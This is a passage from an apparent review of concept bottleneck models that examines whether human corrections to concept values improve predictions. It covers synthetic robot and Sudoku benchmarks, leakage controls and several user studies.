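Many of these models serve purposes other than correcting single predictions. De Santis and colleagues want an interpretable approximation of a black box, and they point out that people can learn from what a network has discovered. Chess grandmasters, for example, have learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. If a pattern is new to human experts, they have no accepted true value to enter, and it would be odd to fault the model for that.

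Correcting every concept would also be impractical. The model that De Santis and colleagues built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 2,648 concepts. At the 0.7 seconds per concept that Shin and colleagues estimated, a full check would take about half an hour per photograph. Partial corrections are much more practical. In the sparse version of the same model, about five concepts account for most of a class's score, and a person could check those in seconds.

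Whether a paper needs an intervention test depends on what it claims. Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts is enough to show that a classifier can work with few scores. Removing the weights that a short explanation leaves out can show whether the explanation is complete. Researchers who claim that editing a weight removes a bias should report accuracy on data where the bias would cause mistakes. They need human labels or edited images to show that scores match their names.

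None of these measurements involves a user correcting concepts, so they don't test the claim that a user can repair a prediction that way. Papers in this area often make this claim about CBMs in general. Tapli and colleagues introduce CBMs as open to human intervention, and Stammer and colleagues call their predictions "inspectable and intervenable". Supporting the claim requires true concept values and a suitable baseline, which Skirzyński and colleagues later obtained by generating images whose concepts they knew.

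Testing interventions on real photographs would not need a huge labeling effort either. For each of their two comparisons, Srivastava and colleagues had three workers look at 200 images and judge which list of five concepts was more reasonable. The same workers could have marked which of the five concepts were visible in each image, and those labels would have been enough for a small intervention test.

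## Robots and Sudoku: measuring the gain over a black-box baseline

An experimenter who draws the images can know the true value of every concept in them. Skirzyński and colleagues built two benchmarks this way, one with cartoon robots and one with Sudoku boards, and used them to test whether corrections make a concept-based model better than a network without concepts.

### The datasets behind 123 papers

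They first reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020. For the ten datasets these papers use most, they checked whether the concept labels are noisy, missing or subjective, and whether correcting a concept would serve a clear practical purpose.

| Dataset | Task | Papers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | Noisy, missing, no clear use |
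| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | Noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Abnormal chest x-rays | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Severity of knee arthritis | 6 | Missing (noise unknown) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | Subjective |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
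| DTD | Material textures | 4 | Subjective, no clear use |

The three most popular datasets all lack a clear use. Every dataset has at least one problem with its concept labels, so when a model responds badly to corrections, a researcher can't easily tell whether the labels or the architecture caused it.

### Improvement and gain

Two formulas separate a model's progress from its advantage. As before, g is the concept encoder and f the task predictor. Let t be the step that replaces some concept values with an expert's answers, and let b be a black box that predicts the label directly. Then

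improvement = P[f(t(g(x), x)) = y] − P[f(g(x)) = y],

gain = P[f(t(g(x), x)) = y] − P[b(x) = y].

The gain equals the improvement minus the black box's initial lead.

### Glorps and Drents

The first benchmark asks a model to sort robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Psychologists had earlier used such robots to study how explanations help people discover concepts. The 7,680 different robots vary in nine body parts. An expert can check any part by looking but can't easily tell the type without help, so a concept-based model should be useful here.

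A known rule sets each robot's label, Glorp or Drent. A robot gets 6 points for each of five features (closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears) and 8 for pointed feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows, and 16.5 is subtracted from every robot's total. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is the logistic function of 4.2 times this score. For example, a robot with three of the 6-point features, flat feet, and no elbows or knees scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees lowers its score to −1.5, which makes it almost certainly a Drent.

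The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse for the detectors to find knees better than chance. The rule's concept list, as given to the models, has seven concepts and leaves out elbows, so nobody can correct that concept.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared four architectures with a black box on this task:

- The standard CBM trains its two halves independently and passes yes-or-no values to a weighted sum.
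- The concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept two vectors computed from the image, and trains with simulated corrections.
- ProbCBM, which Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced to express doubt about hidden or unclear concepts, maps each concept to a cloud of possible vectors. The concept's probability depends on whether these lie nearer to a learned point for "present" or one for "absent", and a correction substitutes one of those points.
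- ECBM, from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses three networks to score how well the image fits the label, the image fits the concepts, and the concepts fit the label. It searches for the combination that fits best.

On bird photographs, ECBM got all 112 concepts right in 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for a CEM, because ECBM's networks learn which concepts occur together. In the robot tests, ECBM predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and then predicts it from the concepts.

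Every model used the same selection rule. For each robot, the rule estimates the probability that the expert's answers would change the predicted type. If that probability is above 0.2, the expert corrects the concepts most likely to change the prediction, up to the budget. "All concepts" therefore means all concepts of the selected robots only.

The black box reached 88%. These are the percentages of correct labels for the other models, averaged over ten runs, when the expert is always right:

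| Model | Rule's concepts: none | Up to 1 | All | Discovered concepts: none | Up to 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

With the rule's concepts, the CBM starts below the black box and ends about 4 points above it. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first correction.

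### The knees

The published rule makes it possible to work out where the CBM's improvement comes from. Assume that all combinations of body parts are equally common. Knees can then change the best guess for only about 31% of robots, namely those with three of the 6-point features and flat feet, or with two and pointed feet. For a model that recognizes every other listed concept perfectly, the rule implies these accuracies:

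| Use of knees | Accuracy implied by the rule |
|---|---|
| The model guesses at random and uses the guess | 84.4% |
| The model ignores knees | 91.3% |
| The model knows the true value | 93.0% |

The first figure almost exactly matches the CBM's 84.5% before corrections, and the last is close to its 92.0% afterwards. So most of the 7.5-point improvement apparently comes from undoing harm caused by the model's own predictor, which learned from true values to give the knees substantial weight but then received random guesses about them. Knowing about the knees adds less than 2 points compared with ignoring them.

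An experiment with a constrained model supports this reading. Experts sometimes fix the sign of a weight to match what they know about a field. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as someone might after noticing that both types have knees. The true weight is negative, so training set the constrained weight to zero. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and the change would have passed a routine check.

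Before any corrections, the constrained CBM was significantly more accurate than the ordinary one. Correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points to its accuracy, compared with about 8 for the ordinary CBM, which then became significantly more accurate than the constrained one. Skirzyński and colleagues rightly present this as a warning that a constraint can remove the benefit of interventions, but the constrained model is still the better choice for anyone who won't be making corrections. It would rank far behind on improvement alone because it had much less lost accuracy to recover.

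### Two interveners with the same accuracy

The 4-point gain also depends on an expert who never makes a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated expert who answers each concept correctly 80% of the time, and with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that received a sharper picture of the robot. Although the language model also answered about 80% of concepts correctly, its answers gave the CBM only 11% of the improvement that perfect answers gave, compared with 42% for the simulated expert.

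These percentages combine the rule's concepts with the discovered ones. Averaged over the three budgets, the language model's answers lowered the CBM's accuracy by 0.8 points with the rule's concepts and raised it by 2.9 points with the discovered ones.

The difference between the interveners again comes from the knees. The language model was right about them only half the time, while the expert was right 80% of the time, as on every other concept. To confirm the cause, the researchers swapped the two interveners' answers on knees and left everything else alone. With up to one correction per robot and the rule's concepts, this was the CBM's accuracy:

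| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An intervener's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, because the selection rule most often picks the concepts that are hardest for the detectors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might detect the knees.

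Even the expert barely raises the CBM above the black box's 88%. More corrections lower it to 86.6% with up to three per robot and 86.0% with all of them. An expert who is wrong a fifth of the time will often replace correct values on the easier concepts. On this task, the CBM clearly beats the black box only if the answers are nearly perfect, or if an imperfect expert corrects only the few concepts where help is needed.

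### The missing feet

In practice, researchers aren't given the concepts a rule uses, so they look at examples and write down what they see. The benchmark imitates this with the robots' feet, which come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat. The training images show only six of these shapes, so the discovered list replaces the single concept "pointed feet" with six concepts, one for each shape an annotator would have seen.

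All ten shapes appear equally often in the test, so 40% of the robots have feet that match nothing on the list. For these robots, all six foot concepts are truly "absent". Even a perfect expert can only confirm this, which doesn't tell the predictor whether the feet are pointed. After full correction, the CBM labels 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. When it uses the rule's concepts instead, the figures are 91% and 93%. The missing concept therefore explains why the corrected CBM stays about 2 points below the black box.

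The other three architectures can all pass on image information that isn't in the concept list, so in principle they could make up for the missing concept. None of them beat the black box after corrections. The researchers knew which concept was missing, so they could look for it inside each model.

The CEM's concept vectors encode whether an unfamiliar foot is pointed or flat, but its predictor makes little use of this information. A small classifier trained on the concept vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed from flat 99% of the time. A classifier trained on familiar feet was right on the unfamiliar ones only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The CEM's own predictor was also trained only on familiar feet. In one run, it separated pointed from flat feet by 8.4 logits for familiar shapes and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones.

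Correcting a concept in ProbCBM removes some image information. If the detector can't recognize that concept, the correction adds little to replace it, because the model's points for "present" and "absent" are then nearly identical. With up to three corrections per robot, ProbCBM's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3%.

This failure is even easier to see in a second version of the task, where 87.5% of robots are Glorps and only those with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents. ProbCBM called every robot a Glorp, so before corrections it scored 87.5% and looked better than the CBM, which scored 83.9%. One perfect correction per robot raised the CBM to 95.2% but didn't change ProbCBM's score.

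ECBM loses the information during training. It uses one summary of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label. Retraining it without the concept part raised its accuracy by 8 points on average over four runs, on both familiar and unfamiliar feet. Learning the incomplete list of concepts had apparently made the summary less informative about the label.

### When machines supply the concepts

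Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three concept sets made without human labeling. In the first, CLIP labeled the discovered concepts. A language model wrote the second, and the third consists of single words that CLIP ranked. For these sets, the CBM was a label-free CBM.

With the CLIP-labeled set, the label-free CBM started at 71.9%. It fell to 60.8% with up to one true correction per robot and to 53.6% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also fell with the language model's concepts, from 72.7% to 64.1%, and with the single words, from 74.2% to 68.4%.

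The CEM scored 84.8% on the CLIP-labeled set both with and without corrections. This is weak evidence that corrections are harmless, because the selection rule chose only about 5% of robots for correction in the CEM on these sets. When a model's prediction rarely depends on its concepts, an expert has few chances to help or harm it by correcting them.

### The own-answer control

Correcting a concept does two things at once. It supplies a value, which may differ from the model's own, and it overwrites whatever else the score contained. The own-answer control separates these effects:

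1. The selection rule chooses robots and concepts as usual.
2. The experimenter rounds the model's own probability for each chosen concept to yes or no, with the cut-off at 0.5.
3. The experimenter enters this answer exactly as if an expert had given it.
4. The experimenter records the change in accuracy and compares it with the change that true values produce for the same robots and concepts.

Suppose a model gives a crest a probability of 0.7. The control enters the value for "present", which is already the model's answer. If the model's prediction then changes, the original prediction must have depended on more than that answer.

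The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three budgets and counting only the robots on which someone intervened. The last column is the difference, which shows the effect of the true values themselves.

| Model and concepts | Own answers | True values | Effect of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, rule's concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
| CEM, rule's concepts | −16.4 | +18.0 | +34.4 |
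| Label-free CBM, CLIP-labeled concepts | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| Label-free CBM, concepts from a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
| CEM, CLIP-labeled concepts | −3.6 | −1.0 | +2.6 |

The standard CBM passes on only yes-or-no values, so replacing its concept values with its own yes-or-no answers changes nothing. For the label-free CBM, this replacement accounts for most or all of the accuracy it loses when it receives true values. This points to leakage, because the replacement removes only information beyond the yes-or-no answer. The CEM also depends on such information, even with the rule's concepts, but in that case the true values more than make up for the loss.

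Like other leakage tests, the control can't show what the extra information was about. Some of the drop could also come from the values the experimenter enters. For the label-free CBM, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores, and a combination of these extremes may be unlike anything in training.

But it is more informative than some leakage scores. On one published measure, ECBM's leakage was close to zero. Its concept scores contained little extra information about the label because, before corrections, it predicted the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

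As a complementary control, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles which concept each true label belongs to, while keeping the number of "present" concepts per image and the overall frequencies the same. If shuffled labels helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from changing the scores, regardless of their meaning. With real labels, accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, and the paper concludes from the control that this gain depends on the match between names and scores. The corrections fixed 60.7% of the original errors but made 9.9% of the originally correct predictions wrong.

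### Sudoku and the work a model saves

The second benchmark measures saved work instead of better decisions. The model receives a completed Sudoku board and decides whether it is valid, meaning that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Each of these 27 constraints is a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues chose Sudoku because a person checks a board in a fixed number of steps, which makes the work a model saves easy to count. They expect the results to hold for document checks too, since those also require many conditions to be met at once.

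A model used for such work needn't answer every time. The set-up comes from Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*. If the predicted probability of "valid" lies between τ and 1 − τ, the model abstains. A person then checks a few concepts that the model selects, instead of the whole board, and the model tries again. The share of boards it answers is its coverage. The work it saves is

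work saved = P[the model answers] − E[|S(x)| / m],

where |S(x)| is the number of concepts that the person checks on board x, and m is 27. For example, if a model ends up answering 88.5% of boards and people check 14% of all constraints to get it there, it saves 74.5% of the work.

The experiment used 600 boards for training, 200 to set the threshold and 200 for testing. Each model had to be 99% accurate on the boards it answered. The images came in two versions, one with 50 pixels per cell and one with 10, where the handwritten digits are hard to read. The table gives the percentage of work saved.

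| Model | 50 pixels: none | Up to 3 checks | All | 10 pixels: none | Up to 3 checks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6 | – | – | 4.3 | – | – |
| CBM | 79.8 | 81.9 | 74.5 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| CEM | 72.5 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 53.4 |
| ProbCBM | 79.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 26.5 |
| ECBM | 53.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 43.4 |

On Sudoku, the concept-based models beat the black box by 77 points before anyone checks a concept, and corrections add only about 2 points more. On the robots, the CBM needed corrections to beat the black box.

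Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the concept-based models benefit from learning to detect violations separately from the rule that combines them. That is plausible, but the black box had other disadvantages. It learned from one label per board, while the concept-based models had 27 more. Their encoders also computed a summary of each row, column and block, which built the layout of the Sudoku rules into their design. The black box used general-purpose image layers and trained for at most 20 passes through the data, compared with up to 100 for the concept detectors. Training a black box with the same 27 summaries on only the "valid" and "invalid" labels would show how much of the lead comes from the concepts.

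Joren and colleagues' results on photographs are more mixed. In warbler recognition with a threshold of 0.05, a network without concepts answered 86% of cases, while the concept-based model answered 74% alone and 90% after people had confirmed some concepts. For skin cancer with a threshold of 0.2, the network without concepts answered 87%, and the concept-based model answered 37% alone and 85% with help. For melanoma with a threshold of 0.1, the network without concepts answered no cases, while the concept-based model answered 14% alone and 73% with help.

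More checking can reduce the work saved. With the sharp Sudoku images, the CBM saved the most work when people could make up to three checks per deferred board. When they could check everything, it saved less than with no checks at all. The cause is its predictor, a weighted sum that gives too little weight to a single violation. Even with perfect concept values, it gave invalid boards with two broken constraints an 89% probability of being valid. About 42% of the boards it had deferred stayed deferred after people had verified all 27 concepts, even though those people already knew the answer by then, since one broken constraint makes a board invalid.

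Someone who knows the rule can use it as the predictor. In a separate test with some wrong training labels, a CBM with the exact rule lost no accuracy. A CBM with a learned predictor lost about 5 points when 30% of the labels were wrong, and the black box lost about 20.

Blurring the images lowered average concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but because each board has 27 concepts, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. Without checks, the CBM's saved work dropped by 21 points.

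### From drawings to photographs

Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. They expect findings to carry over to real tasks that share the same underlying mechanism, but warn that the accuracies and savings may be too optimistic. The tests cover only four designs and leave out IntCEM, which is trained more intensively for corrections, and any black box that receives the expert's answers.

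They checked one finding on real images, that corrections help with human-labeled concepts and not with machine-made ones. Each comparison used a CBM trained on human labels and a label-free CBM:

| Data and model | No corrections | A few | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, human labels | 69.0% | 73.6% (up to 2) | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7% | 60.0% (up to 2) | 68.8% |
| Birds, human labels | 39.6% | 42.5% (up to 10) | 70.6% |
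| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 83.3% (up to 10) | 44.5% |

The results on Derm7pt, a set of close-up photographs of skin lesions with seven concepts labeled by clinicians, match those for the robots. The two models perform equally well at first, and only the one with human labels improves.

The bird test used 25 species and the workers' marks for each photograph, without the majority vote that makes the usual bird results look better. Correcting all 312 concepts raised the human-labeled model's accuracy by 31 points, but correcting up to ten raised it by only 3. These results come from a single run. Without corrections, the label-free model was 14 points more accurate than the human-labeled model with every concept corrected. A user who only wanted the species would therefore do better with the label-free model, even though corrections ruin its accuracy.

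Both checks support the finding about machine-made concepts, but neither includes a black-box baseline, so they don't measure the gain over a black box, which the benchmarks were built to measure.

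## What happens when people make the corrections

In the robot and Sudoku tests, as in most earlier experiments, a program supplied the corrections, and the model's recomputed answer counted as the result. A person decides whether to correct anything, may enter a wrong value, and can reject the model's new answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 people in two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected participants to be familiar with emails but find the email concepts vague, and to be unfamiliar with the birds but find the bird concepts easy to see.

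### Four levels of support

Each CBM had six concepts, three supporting each answer. For the emails, a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment suggested fraud, while an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply suggested a legitimate message. For the birds, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides suggested Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest suggested the Savannah sparrow.

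The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first had no support, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw the six concepts as boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click a box to switch the concept on or off, which updated the model's label.

Everyone judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of them and wrong on two, so its accuracy was 80% for every participant who had its help. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

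| Condition | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% |

A difference counts as significant here if p, the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large, is below 0.05 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. On the emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did significantly better than people without support, and the three kinds didn't differ significantly from each other. On the birds, people who saw the concepts, whether or not they could edit them, did significantly better than people without support, but people who saw only the label did not.

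Editable concepts did not significantly beat the label alone in either study (p = 1 for the emails and 0.637 for the birds), and neither did concepts that people could only look at. These direct comparisons don't support the conclusion that concepts help with birds and labels don't.

The concepts did help one group on emails that the model got wrong. People who could see the concepts but not edit them were right about these emails 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the model's label (p = 0.047). The concepts may have shown the first group that the model had misread the email. People who could edit the concepts had no significant advantage over the label-only group on these emails.

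Anyone who copied the model would have scored 80%. On the birds, people with only the label scored about the same, and people with editable concepts scored 3 points higher. But the published averages imply that, on the bird photographs the model got wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for unaided people. This difference was not significant.

### The people who never edited

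About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the bird accuracy of the group with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The paper's conclusion that interactive CBMs can improve on support without explanations rests largely on this result.

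Excluding people who never edited weakens the comparison because it undoes part of the randomisation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in how careful their members are. But people chose whether to edit, and careful people may be both more likely to edit and better at telling sparrows apart. The exclusion would then remove less careful people from the editing group only. Similar people remain in the label-only group because they had nothing to edit and so can't be identified.

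Suppose that 65% of people in both groups are careful, and that careful people score 82% and the others 73% when they see only the label. The label-only group then averages 79%, as it did in the study. If careful people score 86% with editable concepts, their real gain is 4 points, but the comparison after the exclusion shows a gain of 7.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. The argument has some force, but their supplementary results weaken it, because they show some improvement on the emails too. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to the label-only group, by about 36% on the birds and about 23% on the emails.

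Motivation may also have varied more in the bird study. The researchers dropped 209 of its 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 38 of 401 in the email study. They suggest that people may have found the unfamiliar sparrows less interesting.

The two concept conditions differ only in whether people could edit the concepts. When everyone is kept in the groups, being able to edit added about 1 point on the birds and nothing on the emails. If being able to edit makes no difference to people who don't use it, the 65% who did edit the birds' concepts gained about 1.5 points each on average. Even after the exclusion, the editors did not significantly outperform people who could only look at the concepts (p = 0.71).

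The attention checks also excluded more people from some groups than others. Of the 196 people who failed one in the bird study, 130 had no support and 9 had editable concepts. To fill the gaps, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random, but they found the same results among the first 400. If inattentive people are less accurate, excluding more of them from the unaided group probably raised that group's accuracy and made the benefit of support look smaller.

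### What people changed

People were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In the bird study, the figures were 33% and 5%. But in both studies, they left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

With the bird photographs, people were right in 88% of the cases they edited and 79% of those they didn't. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The bird result is encouraging, but people chose which photographs to edit, and they may have edited more when they could see the bird's markings clearly.

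Bogani and colleagues attribute the weaker results on emails to vague concepts and to people's confidence in their own judgment. The email concepts were harder to agree on. When two of the researchers labeled the study's items independently, they agreed on 74% of the email concepts but 90% of the bird concepts.

Another, simpler explanation is that even perfect corrections could have improved the model very little. On the full set of 1,000 test emails, the CBM was 92.3% accurate with its own concept estimates and about 93% accurate with the recorded true values. Perfect corrections might have helped more on the emails in the study, which included a larger share of the model's mistakes.

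### Why the result is not an oracle curve

The CBM by itself correctly labeled 81.4% of the 59 test photographs of two bird species. When its predictor received the recorded concepts, as it would from an oracle, it labeled all 59 correctly. A perfect score was easy to reach because, as in the usual bird experiments, every bird of a species had the same recorded concepts. People who could edit the concepts reached 83% accuracy.

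The oracle's score is based on the predictor's answers, whereas in the user studies the person gives the answer and the corrected model's output is only advice. Someone can correct every concept and still reject the resulting label, or notice a mistake in the concepts and give a different answer from the model's without clicking anything. Participants were also invited to switch concepts on and off to see whether the label would change, so not every click was meant as a correction.

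The oracle's score therefore doesn't predict how well people will do. They could exceed it, because a person may recognize a fraudulent email for reasons that aren't among the six concepts.

Even a truthful correction could worsen the bird model's prediction, because the researchers had renamed some of its concepts to make them clearer. The box labeled "crested head" showed the output of a detector trained on the dataset's "brown crown" label. The instructions described a crest as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. A participant who saw a Savannah sparrow with a brown crown but no tuft would switch the concept off, removing evidence for the right species.

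Editing had little effect on how people felt about the model. In the bird task, people with editable concepts were more confident in their answers than people without support, but no other differences in confidence were significant. Overall trust in the model was similar in all conditions. In both studies, people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to say that the system could outperform a novice, though this comparison again leaves out people who never edited.

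### Dermatologists and card players

An earlier paper, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also tested CBMs with people. In one trial, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All 12 could change its 22 concepts with sliders, and half also saw maps of the image regions behind each concept.

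Seven of the experts made 93 changes to the model's concept values. These changes generally made the values more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group.

The experts agreed with the model's initial diagnosis in 82% of the cases where they changed nothing and in 66% of those where they made changes. The paper takes this as a sign that interventions help people avoid trusting the model too much. But people may also use the sliders because they already disagree with the diagnosis.

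In a larger trial, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with one of two CBMs that recommended moves. The models' concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The researchers divided the players into eight groups of 13, one for each combination of the two models and four levels of support. One model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%.

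Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 made a total of 243 changes. The researchers classified about two thirds of these as exploration rather than error correction, because a player had moved a slider to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once. An oracle never explores this way, because it only enters values assumed to be true.

Players who saw the concepts chose the best move significantly more often than players who saw only the recommendation. Players who changed concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. With the weaker model and no image maps, those who made changes scored 84.3%, and those who could have but didn't scored 75.7%. With the stronger model, those who made changes scored lower, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. These comparisons have the same problem as the exclusion in the sparrow study, because the players chose whether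 to use the sliders.

Bogani and colleagues criticize both trials for lacking control conditions. In the trial with experts, no one worked without the model, with only its diagnosis, or with concepts that couldn't be changed, so the trial can't separate the effects of seeing the diagnosis, seeing the concepts, and being able to change them. The Blackjack trial had label-only and concept-only groups but no group without support. Every player played one game without the model, with an average accuracy of 74.4%, but this was always the first of 15 games, so some of the later improvement could come from practice.

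People's edits helped more in an earlier system, described in the same paper, that recommended documents and let users edit the concepts behind its suggestions. Their edits made the recommendations 20–47% more accurate. These users presumably know their own interests better than any model does, so they are much closer to an oracle than someone who has just learned to tell two sparrow species apart.

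### Answers from people who are unsure

A person who can't quite see a crest may want to answer "probably". In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people enter a probability instead of a yes or no. A birdwatcher who is 70% sure that the half-hidden cardinal has a crest would enter 0.7. The score becomes 0.4 and the probability of "cardinal" becomes 0.60, compared with 0.73 for a definite yes. The 0.7 reflects how sure the birdwatcher is, but a predictor trained only on 0s and 1s may handle such values badly.

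The researchers first simulated the uncertainty. Each example consisted of ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the task was to count the 1s. Each concept recorded whether a particular digit was a 1. To make the digits ambiguous, they blended each one with a digit of the other kind and changed the concept value to match. Corrections with uncertain values helped CBMs and CEMs much less than definite ones. Training on moderately uncertain values made the models more robust, but training on very uncertain values harmed them.

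The bird dataset contains real uncertainty because its crowdworkers marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels have to be converted into probabilities, but nobody knows what probability a worker meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values and found that the choice could change the intervention curve dramatically. How they distributed the uncertainty across the possible answers also mattered. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and treating every beak shape as doubtful made the corrections considerably less useful.

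To avoid such guesswork, they asked 89 people for probabilities directly. Each person described two bird photographs on all 28 groups of concepts, giving 4,984 sets of answers. About half of the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong. People tended to give values that were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. The most common uncertain answers were 0 and 100, and many people left the slider at its starting value of 50, so the interface influenced some of the answers.

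The researchers checked these probabilities against the average description of each species, which they call an approximation. Some apparent errors may therefore accurately describe an unusual bird.

Entering the human answers into CEMs turned some wrong predictions into right ones and some right predictions into wrong ones. With Skyline, a policy that uses the correct label to choose corrections, accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last corrections lowered it. A good order can postpone the harmful answers, but it can't avoid them if every concept has to receive a human value. The experiment tested human corrections but not human decisions, because the answers were collected in advance from people who never saw a model's prediction.

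### Asking only when the expert is likely to be right

A model could instead learn when to ask a person. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) let the label classifier and every concept classifier pass a question to a person. The training data include people's answers as well as the true ones, so the model can learn where people tend to make mistakes.

For each question, a wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking the person costs an additional λ. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when

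P(model is wrong) > λ + P(person is wrong).

If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a crest and the birdwatcher has a 20% chance, the model should ask the birdwatcher only if λ, the penalty for asking, is below 0.1. The loss that includes this penalty is too hard to minimize directly, so training uses a smoother one. The researchers prove that the best solutions for the smoother loss also minimize the original.

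Tests of the method used recorded and simulated answers rather than people working with the model. One dataset had 10,000 small everyday photographs, with class labels from real people and simulated concept answers that were always correct. With no penalty for asking, the system reached 98.4% accuracy, and the model still supplied the label for about 82% of the photographs. When the penalty was high, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM.

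Unlike most studies of interventions, this one included a black box that could also ask for help, though only with the label. The black box reached 94.7% when there was no penalty for asking and 87.8% when there was a high penalty. The deferring CBM did better than the black box when both got plenty of help, but worse when they got little. Part of the CBM's lead came from the simulated concept answers, which the black box could not use. Every class also had a fixed list of 16 concepts, so perfect answers about them narrowed down the class.

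On the bird photographs, the simulated people always knew the species but could be wrong about the concepts, at rates based on the crowdworkers' recorded uncertainty. In one example, the model passed 5 of a sparrow's 112 concepts to a simulated person, whose answers corrected the predicted species. Over the whole test, though, concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. A version that could pass on only the species decision did just as well as the full one, so Pugnana and colleagues conclude that passing concepts to fallible people brought no advantage there. They set the same penalty for passing on a concept as for passing on a species, although they expect concepts to be easier for people to provide.
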